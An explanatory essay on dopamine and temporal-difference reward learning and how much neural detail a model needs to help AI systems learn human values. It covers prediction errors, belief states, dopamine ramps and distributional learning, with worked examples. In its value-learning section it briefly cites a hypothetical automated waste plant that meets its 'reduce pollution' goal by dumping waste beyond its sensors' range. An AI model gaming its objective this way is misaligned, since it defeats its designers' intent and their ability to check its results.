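# How detailed models of dopamine and reward learning must be to inform AI alignment with human values

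## Reward, value and human values, and what a brain model could add

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an animal or artificial agent learns from experience to act in ways that bring it reward. Psychologists and computer scientists developed its mathematics, and since the 1990s neuroscientists have used it to explain the activity of brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes how advances in the theory have been closely linked to experiments on the brain ever since.

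Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with what people care about, hope to use research on dopamine and reward learning. A good model of how the brain learns from reward might help an AI system work out what people value, or even come to value similar things itself. But neuroscientists disagree about what dopamine signals, and their disagreements range from small refinements to rival theories. It is unclear how many of these must be settled before a brain model is good enough for alignment. The first obstacle to answering this is that neuroscience and alignment use the word "value" for different things.

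### What a smoker values

About 28.8 million American adults smoked cigarettes in 2022. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues report from a national survey that 67.7% of them wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. Whether these people value smoking depends on what "value" means.

Reward is the signal that a learning system treats as good or bad in itself, before any learning about what predicts it. For the smoker, the reward is something that nicotine sets off in the brain, and the cigarette only delivers the nicotine. Experimenters tend to blur this distinction in the laboratory, because they hand over juice or food and call that the reward. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue that all rewards are ultimately internal.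 They add that the brain's rewards have many components, such as food, sleep and affection, and that many of these fade as the body's need passes and change over a lifetime.

Value, in the technical sense, belongs to a situation. It is the total future reward that a learner predicts from there, usually with a discount for delay. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, write it as

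Vₜ = E(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

where r is the reward at each moment, E stands for the average expectation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards lying further off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cigarette brings a reward of 10 and that γ is 0.9. Ignoring everything else, lighting up has a value of 10, taking out the packet one step earlier has a value of 9, and walking to the smoking area one step before that has a value of 8.1. A disease worth −100 that lies a hundred steps ahead subtracts less than 0.003. Addiction involves much more than steep discounting, but the sum illustrates the definition: a person's brain can assign a high value to a situation that the person would rather avoid.

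Human values are what people care about and would endorse on reflection, and most of the smokers in the survey reject smoking on reflection. Pleasure is also a poor guide to what they do. Robinson and Berridge (2024) point out in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that nicotine is not strongly pleasurable, and that in addiction the urge to take a drug can last for months or years after a person stops, often "despite a sincere desire to quit". In their theory, dopamine drives this urge, which they call "wanting", but does not affect liking.

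VanFrank and colleagues list social desirability among the possible biases in their survey data, and an economist might object that a smoker's real preference is shown by what they buy, not by what they tell interviewers. But about half of the smokers had tried to quit, which takes effort, and the objection also assumes that a person has only one layer of preference. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that this assumption fails. A drug addict may desire a drug and also desire not to desire it. In a test for young children, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray although they understand the rule, and it would be odd to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

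In Sotala's own proposal, human values are closer to the technical sense of value than the smoker example suggests. Sotala treats them as concepts that group together situations in which a person has received reward, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain's value function, in this account, is partly encoded in pleasant or unpleasant feeling. Where wanting and liking differ, Sotala gives priority to liking, because wanting without liking looks more like compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. The choice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from reinforcement learning, so someone has to judge which of the brain's mechanisms should count towards a person's values.

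### The value learning problem

In AI, the gap between what a system pursues and what people care about is a design problem. Soares writes in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", but its formal goal may fit its designers' intentions poorly. The paper's opening example is a system told to find a process that eliminates cancer cells from a human body. That goal leaves out most of what the designers care about, including whether anybody consents to the experiments. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) describe an automated waste plant that could meet its goal, "reduce pollution", by dumping the waste in a neighbouring region, beyond the range of its sensors.

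In value learning, an AI system infers or acquires human values from evidence, so that nobody has to write them all down by hand. Imitating human behaviour well is not enough, because a system that faithfully copied the smoker would order more cigarettes. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger aim as learning "what humans care about" well enough that an AI could serve it better than people can themselves. The essay also warns that success would be enough for safety only under the unrealistic assumption of unlimited data and computing power.

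The classic method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) observes that such methods assume a person acts effectively towards what they value. That assumption gives the wrong answer for a smoker who has just failed to quit, and a model of the brain might help in such cases.

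### Three uses for a brain model

The most direct hope is to read rewards from neural signals. Suppose that dopamine neurons report a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted. In symbols the error is δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ, and rearranging gives

rₜ = δₜ + Vₜ − γVₜ₊₁

Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers might recover the brain's reward function in this way, without full IRL. But the observer needs the person's value predictions as well as δ, because both appear in the equation, and has to reconstruct those predictions from earlier errors and an assumed learning rule. A further complication, according to the roadmap, is that dopamine signals differ from cell to cell, depend on the animal's internal state and drift over time.

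Recent attempts to train machines on human brain signals use much cruder measurements. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, fitted 25 volunteers with a headband that tracks blood flow at the front of the brain. The volunteers watched or steered agents in two simple games and a robot-arm simulation, and the researchers used classifiers to estimate from the signal how well the agent was doing. The classifiers reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 100% is perfect) of 67% when sorting performance into two grades and 46% with three.

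A follow-up by Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. The robot learned faster when the decoded signal adjusted its estimates of how good each action was, though the gain shrank as the researchers added noise to the decoder. Adding the signal to the reward itself made little or no difference. The more important limit is that the decoder learned to detect whether the robot's actions were close to optimal for a task the experimenters had chosen, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged those actions differently. The work therefore shows that a brain signal can speed up learning towards a known goal, but leaves open whether anyone could use such a signal to discover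 one.

A brain model could also help observers interpret ordinary evidence about values, such as purchases. Every inference from behaviour to values relies on a learner model, an assumption about how rewards shape a person's learning, choices and neural signals. If the model assumes that people effectively pursue what they value, buying cigarettes is evidence that the buyer ranks smoking above health. If the model includes cue-triggered urges that the buyer does not endorse, the same purchase is weak evidence about values, and abandoned attempts to quit carry more weight. Mineault and colleagues think that combining inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with brain data could ease two long-standing problems with IRL: many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the results depend on assumptions about rationality. Few researchers have tried this, and most of the studies they cite infer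 rewards from behaviour alone and only afterwards compare the result with brain activity.

The remaining use is to build human-like drives into an AI. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored what signals should drive learning. It draws on Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who proposes to find the innate drives behind human social and moral feeling, edit them and install them in a machine. Innate drives are genetically specified sources of reward, such as hunger, pain and social responses. The essay acknowledges that Byrnes's account has little to offer AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, and that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

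Sarma and colleagues suggest a rough division of human values into three parts: reward systems that all mammals share, such as care, fear and play; human elaborations of these, such as gift giving and group membership; and the products of deliberation and culture. A machine with mammalian drives would still have to learn what comes from culture. The wish to give up smoking, for example, probably owes a good deal to medical knowledge and public argument. Sarma and colleagues want the division mainly as a head start for learning, so that an AI needs fewer examples and makes fewer dangerous mistakes while it learns.

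### The parts of the brain involved

The dopamine neurons that matter for reward learning are in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain (the upper part of the brainstem), the substantia nigra pars compacta and the ventral tegmental area. They project mainly to the striatum, a large structure below the cortex where, on the standard view, the brain stores its predictions of reward. According to Bech and colleagues, the substantia nigra projects to the upper (dorsal) striatum, and the ventral tegmental area projects mainly to the lower (ventral) striatum, also known as the nucleus accumbens.

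The striatum has two main types of output cell, D1 and D2 neurons, named after their dopamine receptors. D1 neurons promote actions and D2 neurons suppress them. *Neuroplasticity in Parkinson's disease* explains that dopamine excites D1 neurons and inhibits D2 neurons. Dopamine also governs what both types learn. According to *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, D1 neurons strengthen patterns of activity that coincide with a rise in dopamine, and D2 neurons strengthen patterns that coincide with a fall. If a puff on a cigarette brings a burst of dopamine, the connections onto D1 neurons that were active just beforehand grow stronger, and the smoker becomes more likely to reach for the packet next time.

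The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps regulate bodily needs and social behaviour. *Hormones and Neuropeptide Receptor Heteromers in the Ventral Tegmental Area* lists it as one of the three main sources of input to the ventral tegmental area, which is part of the midbrain. Electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus makes rodents eat voraciously, and they will press a lever to get more stimulation. In Byrnes's view, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives, and the striatum and cortex do the learning.

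### Marr's three levels

All of this can be modeled at many levels of detail. The usual way to sort them comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure and representations it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a shopper picking a breakfast cereal. At the computational level, the shopper is weighing costs against benefits. At the algorithmic level, the shopper is running some process that generates and compares options, and at the implementation level, the shopper is a set of active neural circuits. Different algorithms can solve the same problem. The shopper might calculate the expected value of every box, follow a rule of thumb, or imagine a few outcomes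 and average them. Any of these algorithms could run on neurons or on silicon.

*Reinforcement learning with Marr* (2016) describes reinforcement learning as the "poster child" of Marr's levels for many people. The problem is to maximise reward over time, there are standard algorithms for doing so, and some quantities in those algorithms resemble signals in the brain. The paper also finds open questions at every level.

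Mineault and colleagues sort proposals for brain-inspired AI safety by Marr's levels, placing the search for the brain's reward functions at the computational level, digital copies of sensory systems at the algorithmic level, and biophysical simulation of a whole brain at the implementation level. They warn that no single level is likely to be enough. Detailed simulation is probably many years off and wasteful of computing power, but working only at the abstract levels could miss whatever makes human behaviour robust, since it is hard to predict which properties of the brain are critical. They therefore advise working across all the levels. That is reasonable for a research programme, but it gives little help to someone deciding what to leave out of a particular model. The levels are also not a ranking of details by importance. Pillow (2024) complains that Marr unduly favoured the computational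 level, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some philosophers of science see the levels as simplified descriptions of a single mechanism rather than independent layers to choose between.

The four main accounts of dopamine sit at different places in the scheme:

- The single-prediction-error account pairs an algorithm with an implementation, by identifying the firing of dopamine neurons with the error term of a learning rule; *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper linking this account to behavioural therapy for autism, reports continuing debate about how far the match extends.
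- The distributional account keeps the problem of predicting reward but changes the representation, so that dopamine neurons together learn the spread of possible rewards as well as the average.
- The account on which different dopamine neurons carry different signals starts from the implementation, with findings such as that of *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum form an anatomically distinct subclass*, where cells serving the rear of the striatum received far fewer inputs from the ventral striatum than other dopamine neurons did.
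- The retrospective account reaches up to the computational level, because it changes the problem from predicting rewards to finding the causes of events that have already happened, which The Transmitter's *Reward prediction error* page describes as helping us to "look back".

### When a detail matters

A detail in a model of reward learning matters for alignment if leaving it out changes a conclusion about what someone values. This can be tested by giving two learner models that differ in one respect the same evidence about a person, then comparing what follows about the person's values. If the conclusions agree, the simpler model is enough for that purpose, even if the biology behind the richer one is solid. The test applies to computational details as well as wiring, because the level at which two models disagree doesn't settle whether the disagreement affects the conclusion.

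If the richer model of the smoker only spreads one error signal over thousands of neurons that all carry the same signal, it predicts the same purchases and failed attempts to quit, and an observer draws the same conclusion from them. If it instead separates wanting from liking, a purchase no longer counts as an endorsement of smoking, and the conclusion might change from "prefers to smoke" to "would welcome help in stopping". An AI assistant would act differently on those two conclusions.

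The test measures sensitivity to detail, so two models can agree and both be wrong. Its result also depends on the evidence. Someone inferring rewards from a handful of dopamine neurons needs to know what those particular cells signal, while someone working from shopping records may not. For an AI with built-in drives, there is no person to interpret, so the test checks what the AI itself would come to value if its designers left the detail out.

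## The view that a single prediction error is enough

The simplest learner model with serious support in neuroscience has a single error signal and one stored number for each situation. Its defenders accept that dopamine neurons vary, but argue that reward prediction error still explains most of what these neurons contribute to learning. They also argue that many apparent exceptions arise because experimenters misjudged what the animal expected. If they are right, alignment researchers can leave much of the biology out of their models.

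### The rule

Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects each value prediction by comparing it with the next reward plus the next prediction. The difference is the prediction error introduced earlier,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

and the learner then moves its old prediction a fraction of the way towards the new evidence:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The fraction α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate.

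Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice follows it. The juice is worth 1, α is 0.5, and γ is 1, so delay doesn't reduce the juice's value. The animal has no reason to expect anything before the light, so the value of that period stays at 0. An error can arise at two moments. When the light comes on, no juice has arrived yet, so the error is the light's current value. When the juice arrives, there is nothing left to predict, so the error is 1 minus the light's value.

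| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

Over the first three trials, the prediction error moves from the juice to the light, although the juice is as good as ever. On the fourth trial, the experimenter withholds the juice, and the error turns sharply negative at the time the juice was due.

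If a tone then comes before the light, the tone also gains value, because the light already predicts juice. The learner can learn about the tone without waiting for the juice or remembering everything that led up to it. Older rules such as the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 also based learning on surprise, but they treated each trial as a single unit and ignored the timing of events within it.

### Monkeys, juice and a light

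Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched this arithmetic to recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the burst came after the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate when the juice would normally have arrived, more than a second after the light. Nothing in the room changed at that moment, so the dip must have depended on an internal prediction of when the juice was due.

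A single stored value for the light, as in the table, can't produce a dip with such precise timing. The 1997 model therefore treats the light as a row of signals, one for each time step since it came on, and gives each signal its own weight. The prediction at time t is

V(t) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is 1 exactly i steps after the light and 0 at all other times. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at its own time step. In a simulation with the reward 20 steps after the cue, the model's error followed the same course over learning as the activity of the real neurons. But Schultz and colleagues admitted that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain represents a stimulus over such stretches of time. They had to assume a scheme, and critics of the theory have been pressing on that assumption ever since.

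Schultz and colleagues also argued in 1997 that there is only one signal. They reasoned that the ventral tegmental area receives input from so many regions that the information must arrive there as a single number, which the dopamine neurons then broadcast widely. The recordings seemed to support this. Different neurons responded in much the same way, each type of response appeared in 55 to 80% of them, and a morsel of apple had the same effect as a drop of juice. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salty water did not cause bursts.

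Later experiments tested the match more strictly. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) describes a task with several steps in which the expected sum of future rewards was highest in the middle of the sequence, and the neurons' responses followed that profile closely. Schultz also explains that dopamine neurons fire only three to five times a second at rest, so they can triple their rate when a reward is better than expected but have little room to slow down when it is worse. The length of the pause in firing makes up for this, because it grows with the size of the shortfall.

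The most encouraging of these results for anyone interested in values is that dopamine neurons tracked what a delayed reward was worth to the monkey. Monkeys chose between rewards at different delays, and their choices implied that a reward lost 25% of its worth when it came after 4 seconds instead of 2, 50% after 8 seconds and 75% after 16. Dopamine responses to the cues also fell with delay, even though the amount of reward never changed. However, the monkeys' choices don't quite fit the simple rule of one fixed γ, under which a reward that lost 25% of its worth between 2 and 4 seconds would lose 87% by 16 seconds. The monkeys discounted steeply at first and then more gently, along a hyperbola.

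### A circuit that subtracts

These recordings show that dopamine activity resembles a TD error, but not how neurons could carry out the subtraction. The best evidence on that comes from a preprint, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025). Natural rewards trigger learning across the brain, so the researchers instead used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light, to stimulate dopamine axons directly in one part of the nucleus accumbens. They matched the strength of the stimulation to the effect of a drop of water. The mice smelled one odour that preceded stimulation on 75% of trials and another that preceded nothing.

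Over training, the five stimulated mice developed all the signs in the table above: a rise in dopamine at the first odour, a dip when the expected stimulation did not come, and a weaker response to stimulation that the odour had predicted. The learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues attributed this to the deliberately minimal stimulation, or to the lack of something that a natural reward would provide.

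Meanwhile, the D1 neurons in the same area came to respond more strongly to the odour that predicted stimulation, while the D2 neurons did not. The D1 neurons did not react to the dopamine itself. Both D1 results are what we would expect of a stored value, since V is a prediction of reward and not a response to it.

The group then took mice that had learned nothing about the odours and stimulated their D1 neurons in seven patterns, including steady trains of pulses and rising and falling ramps. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when the D1 activity began and dipped when it stopped. During a long steady train they settled below their resting level, and stronger stimulation pushed them lower. A circuit that only detects change would return to its resting level during the steady train. The TD rule instead predicts a drop, because when a value V holds steady and no reward arrives, it gives δ = (γ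 − 1)V, which is negative when γ is less than 1.

The circuit does this through D1 activity, which first excites dopamine neurons and slightly later inhibits them. At any instant, the dopamine neurons in effect receive the current value minus the value a moment earlier. A model with one such subtraction predicted dopamine release well in held-out test data (R² of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). A model without the subtraction did worse, and additional subtractions did not help. Because the mice were untrained, the subtraction must be built into the wiring. D1 neurons are inhibitory, so they presumably excite dopamine neurons indirectly, by silencing other cells that normally inhibit them.

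Campbell and colleagues also checked that the accumbens matters when the reward is real. They trained mice to expect water after an odour, then temporarily silenced the area with a drug. While it was silenced, dopamine neurons responded less to the odour and far more to the water that followed, as though the water were a surprise again. Their response to water given without the odour did not change.

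The balance between the two effects of D1 activity determines γ, so the experiment gives an estimate of a mouse's discount factor at a particular connection in the brain. The estimate was about 0.53 per second, close to one earlier estimate of 0.56 but far from another of about 0.9. At 0.53 per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 0.2% of its value, while at 0.9 it keeps about 35%. Neither figure could describe how a person who saves for retirement values the future. An observer who found a similar number in a human brain and treated it as a measure of that person's attitude to the future would conclude that they cared about almost nothing beyond the next minute.

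Other neuroscientists welcomed the result, with reservations. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that Nathaniel Daw of Princeton said it strengthens the prediction-error model. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham wanted evidence that the stimulation changes an animal's choices, since the study had measured only facial movements.

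Some of that evidence comes from a second preprint, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025). Mice turned a wheel left or right to earn bursts of stimulation to dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. One direction gave access to the stimulation 70% of the time and the other 10%, and the two swapped without warning. The mice followed the better side. In recordings from 5,109 units in the striatum of eight mice, about a fifth of the neurons tracked the changing value of each action. Stimulating dopamine neurons was therefore enough to create value signals further along the pathway, as the theory requires.

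But the values were most common in the middle part of the upper striatum (27% of neurons) and least common in the nucleus accumbens (14%), although the theory would most naturally place them in the accumbens, the main target of these dopamine neurons. The accumbens had instead learned to respond to a sound that signalled stimulation was available, and the mice turned out to be working for the sound rather than the stimulation itself. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that dopamine first makes a cue valuable, and the animal then learns from the cue which action to take. This is similar to the example of the tone and the light above, and it fits the odour responses that Campbell and colleagues found in the accumbens.

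The wheel experiment also illustrates how little ordinary behaviour reveals about the learning rule. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues fitted several models to the mice's choices. Some models learned the value of each action, and others directly adjusted the tendency to choose it. All fitted about equally well, and the researchers could not tell them apart even in simulated data where they knew which model had generated the choices. They had not designed the task to distinguish the models. Still, someone who wants to know only which side a mouse prefers would get much the same answer from any of them.

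### What the animal thinks is going on

The TD rule assigns values to situations, or states, and an experimenter can easily be wrong about which state an animal thinks it is in. If someone hears a key in the front door, the value of that moment depends on whether they expect a partner or a burglar. When the evidence is ambiguous, the learner can hold a belief state, which gives each possible situation a probability, and average the situations' values weighted by those probabilities.

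Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, designed an experiment around this idea. Eleven mice learned that one odour always came before a drop of sugar water, in blocks of five trials. The drops were small (1 microlitre) in some blocks and big (10 microlitres) in others. The odour was the same in both, so a mouse could tell which block it was in only by tasting the first drop. After thousands of trials, the researchers added rare blocks with drops of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres.

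If the mouse had a single expectation for the odour, a bigger drop should always produce a bigger error. A mouse that believes in two kinds of block will probably conclude from a first drop of 4 microlitres that this is a small block, expect about 1, and find the second drop better than expected. After a first drop of 8, it will conclude that this is a big block, expect about 10, and find the second drop worse than expected. On the first trial of the new blocks, dopamine responses rose steadily with drop size. On the second trial they no longer rose steadily, and the mice then licked more in anticipation after the smaller new drops and less after the larger ones, as the belief-state model predicts.

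Mice making choices also seem to hold beliefs of this kind. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, compared eight models on a task where one of two ports gave water 75% of the time and the rewarded port switched without notice. The models in which the mouse updated a belief about which port was currently good matched dopamine release in the accumbens better than the others did. The models were closer in how well they fit the mice's choices, because a TD-style learner that also updates its value estimate for the port it didn't choose can produce much of the same behaviour.

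Beliefs matter for alignment because a prediction error can't be interpreted without knowing the expectation behind it. An observer who had the right learning rule but assumed a single expectation would see a second drop of 4 microlitres produce a positive error and a second drop of 8 produce a negative one, and might wrongly conclude that the mouse prefers less sugar water to more.

### Ramps, and whether the theory can fail

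Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, is the most persistent critic of the single-error view. His laboratory has proposed a rival model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), in which rewards and other meaningful events trigger a search of memory for their causes. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, he argues against the single-error view, starting with a pattern of activity that should not occur if that view is correct.

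When rodents run along a track towards a reward, dopamine often rises steadily as they get closer. These ramps persist in animals that know the task well. If the ramps were TD errors, they should disappear with learning, because an error late in the run raises the values of earlier positions until no error remains. For example, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a reward of 1, a position worth 0.81 leads to one worth 0.9 after learning, so the error between them is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.

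Some researchers concluded that dopamine in these tasks signals value itself, which rises on the way to a goal. Others kept the prediction error and looked for something that would stop the values from settling, such as forgetting or uncertainty about position. Namboodiri objects that the uncertainty account needs a separate system to correct biased values, and so loses the simple link between error and learning that made the prediction-error theory attractive.

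Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, offer a newer explanation. They start from the common view that the brain has two ways of estimating value. Cached values are the ones the striatum stores and slowly corrects by TD learning. Inferred values come from knowledge of the world, such as how far away the goal is and what is there. A rat that has found food once at the end of a corridor can infer at once that every spot on the way is promising, while its cached values have barely moved. Priestley and Akam propose that the brain uses the inferred values to train the cached ones:

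V_net = kV_inferred + (1 − k)V_cached

δ = r + γV_net(next) − V_cached(now)

Here k is the weight given to inference. The inferred value appears only in the first part of the error, which is the target for learning. The second part is the prediction to be corrected, so it should contain only the cached value.

This lopsided arrangement makes the error ramp up as the rat nears the reward. If γ is 0.9, k is 0.5, the reward at the end of the track is 1, and the rat knows where the reward is but has no cached values yet, the error is 0.17 ten steps from the goal, 0.30 at five steps and 0.36 at three. The ramp gradually disappears as the cached values approach the inferred ones. In simulations, this learner's cached values became accurate sooner than those of an ordinary TD learner. When Priestley and Akam put inferred values into both parts of the error, learning was slower than with no inference.

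The account fits two findings that had been hard to explain together. Guru and colleagues found that ramps in mice fade over long training, well after the animals' behaviour has settled, and return when the experimenters move the rewards. Krausz and colleagues found that getting or missing a reward at a goal just once changes the height of the ramp on the next visit, even when the rat arrives by another route. If ramps do fade in a stable environment, much of Namboodiri's first objection no longer applies, because a prediction error can produce a slowly fading ramp.

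So far, the theory's support comes from simulations of other people's experiments, and some of these simulations needed extra assumptions. To reproduce what happens when an animal pauses after a sudden jump along a virtual track, Priestley and Akam switched off the influence of inferred values, assuming that a stationary animal predicts no reward. They also assume that the animal knows its distance from the goal from the start. But the theory makes predictions that experiments could disprove. Silencing the pathway from the frontal cortex to dopamine neurons should abolish ramps, and stimulating it should produce a burst without the later dip that Campbell and colleagues saw when they stimulated D1 neurons.

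Inferred values would matter in practice to someone studying people. A person who reads that a favourite brand of spinach is contaminated stops buying it that day because their belief about the brand has changed, even though they still like spinach. An observer who assumed that all values are cached would expect the habit to fade over several bad experiences, and could explain the sudden stop only by supposing that the person no longer likes spinach.

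More broadly, Namboodiri objects that "reward prediction error" now names a family of models. Different experiments call for different models, and he knows of no single version that accounts for them all. He argues that the theory can never be proven wrong if each success counts for the whole family but each failure counts against only one model. Some colleagues have told him that the theory isn't meant to be falsifiable and is better seen as a tool for thinking.

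In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme says Namboodiri's experiments may have refuted one version of the prediction-error model but fall far short of refuting the whole class. Paton's group ran the same tests and found that prediction-error models could explain most of the data. Namboodiri accepts the distinction but says an animal can't use a different algorithm for each paper. Samuel Gershman of Harvard says he would drop prediction-error theory at once if the evidence were compelling enough.

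Namboodiri worries most about modellers' freedom to choose the states, meaning the situations that the animal distinguishes. TD learning describes how values change once a modeller has chosen the states, but it doesn't specify what they are. A modeller with enough freedom to change them could fit almost any data.

A recent experiment shows both that this freedom is real and how researchers might limit it. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that an odour led to water 75% of the time. One group then received extra water without warning, while another received the same extra water after a different odour. In both groups, the first odour still led to water 75% of the time. The extra water without warning made mice lick less at the first odour and greatly reduced their dopamine response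 to it. When the second odour came before the extra water, licking at the first odour did not change and the dopamine response to it fell much less.

TD learning can explain the effect of the unannounced water if waiting between trials counts as a state with its own value. Free water makes waiting more valuable, so the odour's arrival is less of an improvement. But the prediction depends on how the states are defined. A version with no states between trials predicted no change in either group, and one in which the mouse timed the whole task perfectly predicted a fall in both. Qian and colleagues had to design a better set of states by hand to match what the mice did, which is the kind of adjustment Namboodiri has in mind.

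They then trained artificial neural networks with the TD rule and let them form their own internal states, and the result was similar to the hand-made version. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), takes the study as support for TD learning against its recent challengers. The networks are the more convincing part of the reply because nobody chose their states to fit the mouse data. But they don't yet provide the single model for every experiment that Namboodiri asks for.

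### The case for keeping it simple

Even so, the simple model can correct some natural mistakes about values, such as treating the size of a dopamine burst as a measure of how much a person values something. In the table, the juice is worth as much on the third trial as on the first, but the prediction error it causes has fallen from 1 to 0.25. A system that ranked the things in a person's life by the dopamine bursts they produce would put novelties at the top and a reliably good dinner near the bottom.

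People also pursue things that have only predicted reward, just as the mice worked for a sound. They may keep pursuing them for some time after the reward has gone. If the juice never returns after the fourth trial, the light's value falls from 0.4375 to about 0.22 and then 0.11, while an observer would see an animal still responding to a light that juice no longer follows. Neither point depends on which dopamine neurons do what, or on how the brain keeps time. A richer model would change the numbers but not the warning, so the extra detail adds little for someone who wants to avoid these particular errors.

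A simpler model also needs less data to fit. A few weeks of someone's purchases might be enough to estimate a learning rate and a discount factor, but they would not be enough to estimate a separate learning rate for each of many kinds of dopamine neuron.

The model doesn't specify what counts as a reward. The reward r is an input to the equation, so two people with the same α, the same γ and the same wiring could want opposite things because different events count as rewards for them. Mesa reports that Daw made the same point about the Harvard circuit, saying it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place. The rule also doesn't represent whether people endorse what they want, so it describes a smoker who is desperate to quit and a contented one in the same way.

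Reducing everything to a single number also discards information. If apple and juice cause the same burst, the burst can't show whether the monkey was hungry or thirsty. Information about risk is lost too, because V is an average. A certain reward of 1 and a coin toss between 2 and nothing have the same value in this model, though many people would pay to avoid the coin toss.

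## The view that dopamine neurons learn a distribution of outcomes

Distributional reinforcement learning makes many predictions of the same reward, some above the average and some below. Together they describe the spread of possible outcomes, which preserves information about risk that a single average loses. AI researchers developed the method for artificial agents, and neuroscientists then found that it could explain why dopamine neurons differ in their responses to the same reward. The account keeps the temporal-difference (TD) rule but has many prediction errors where the simple model has one. There is now good evidence that the brain represents the spread of rewards, but it is much less clear whether animals base their choices on it.

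### Learning from good and bad surprises

In the simple model, a prediction moves by the same fraction of the error whether the reward is better or worse than expected. In the distributional model, each predictor i has one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺δᵢ if δᵢ is positive

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻δᵢ if δᵢ is negative

The balance between the two rates is

τᵢ = αᵢ⁺ / (αᵢ⁺ + αᵢ⁻)

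Researchers call a predictor optimistic if its τ is above 0.5 and pessimistic if its τ is below 0.5.

Suppose a mouse smells one odour that always precedes 4 microlitres (µL) of water and another that precedes either 2 or 6 µL with equal probability. An optimistic predictor with α⁺ = 0.3 and α⁻ = 0.1 has τ = 0.75. If its prediction for the risky odour is 4, a big drop raises the prediction by 0.6 and a small drop lowers it by only 0.2, so it rises over many trials. At 5, a big drop raises it by 0.3 × 1 and a small drop lowers it by 0.1 × 3, so the changes cancel on average. In general, a predictor settles at the value V where α⁺(6 − V) = α⁻(V − 2), which gives V = 2 + 4τ.

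For the certain odour, every predictor settles at 4, because the errors stop only when the prediction is exactly right. The unequal learning rates affect how quickly each one gets there.

| τ | Prediction for the certain odour | Prediction for the risky odour | Error if 4 µL followed the risky odour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The last column shows the theory's most surprising prediction: the same drop of water should cause a positive prediction error in some dopamine neurons and a negative one in others.

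Such a predictor settles at a value that statisticians call an expectile. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the τ-expectile as the prediction that minimises a weighted squared error, with weight τ on outcomes above the prediction and 1 − τ on outcomes below it. When τ is 0.5, the weights are equal and the expectile is the mean, so the single-error model is the special case in which every predictor has this τ.

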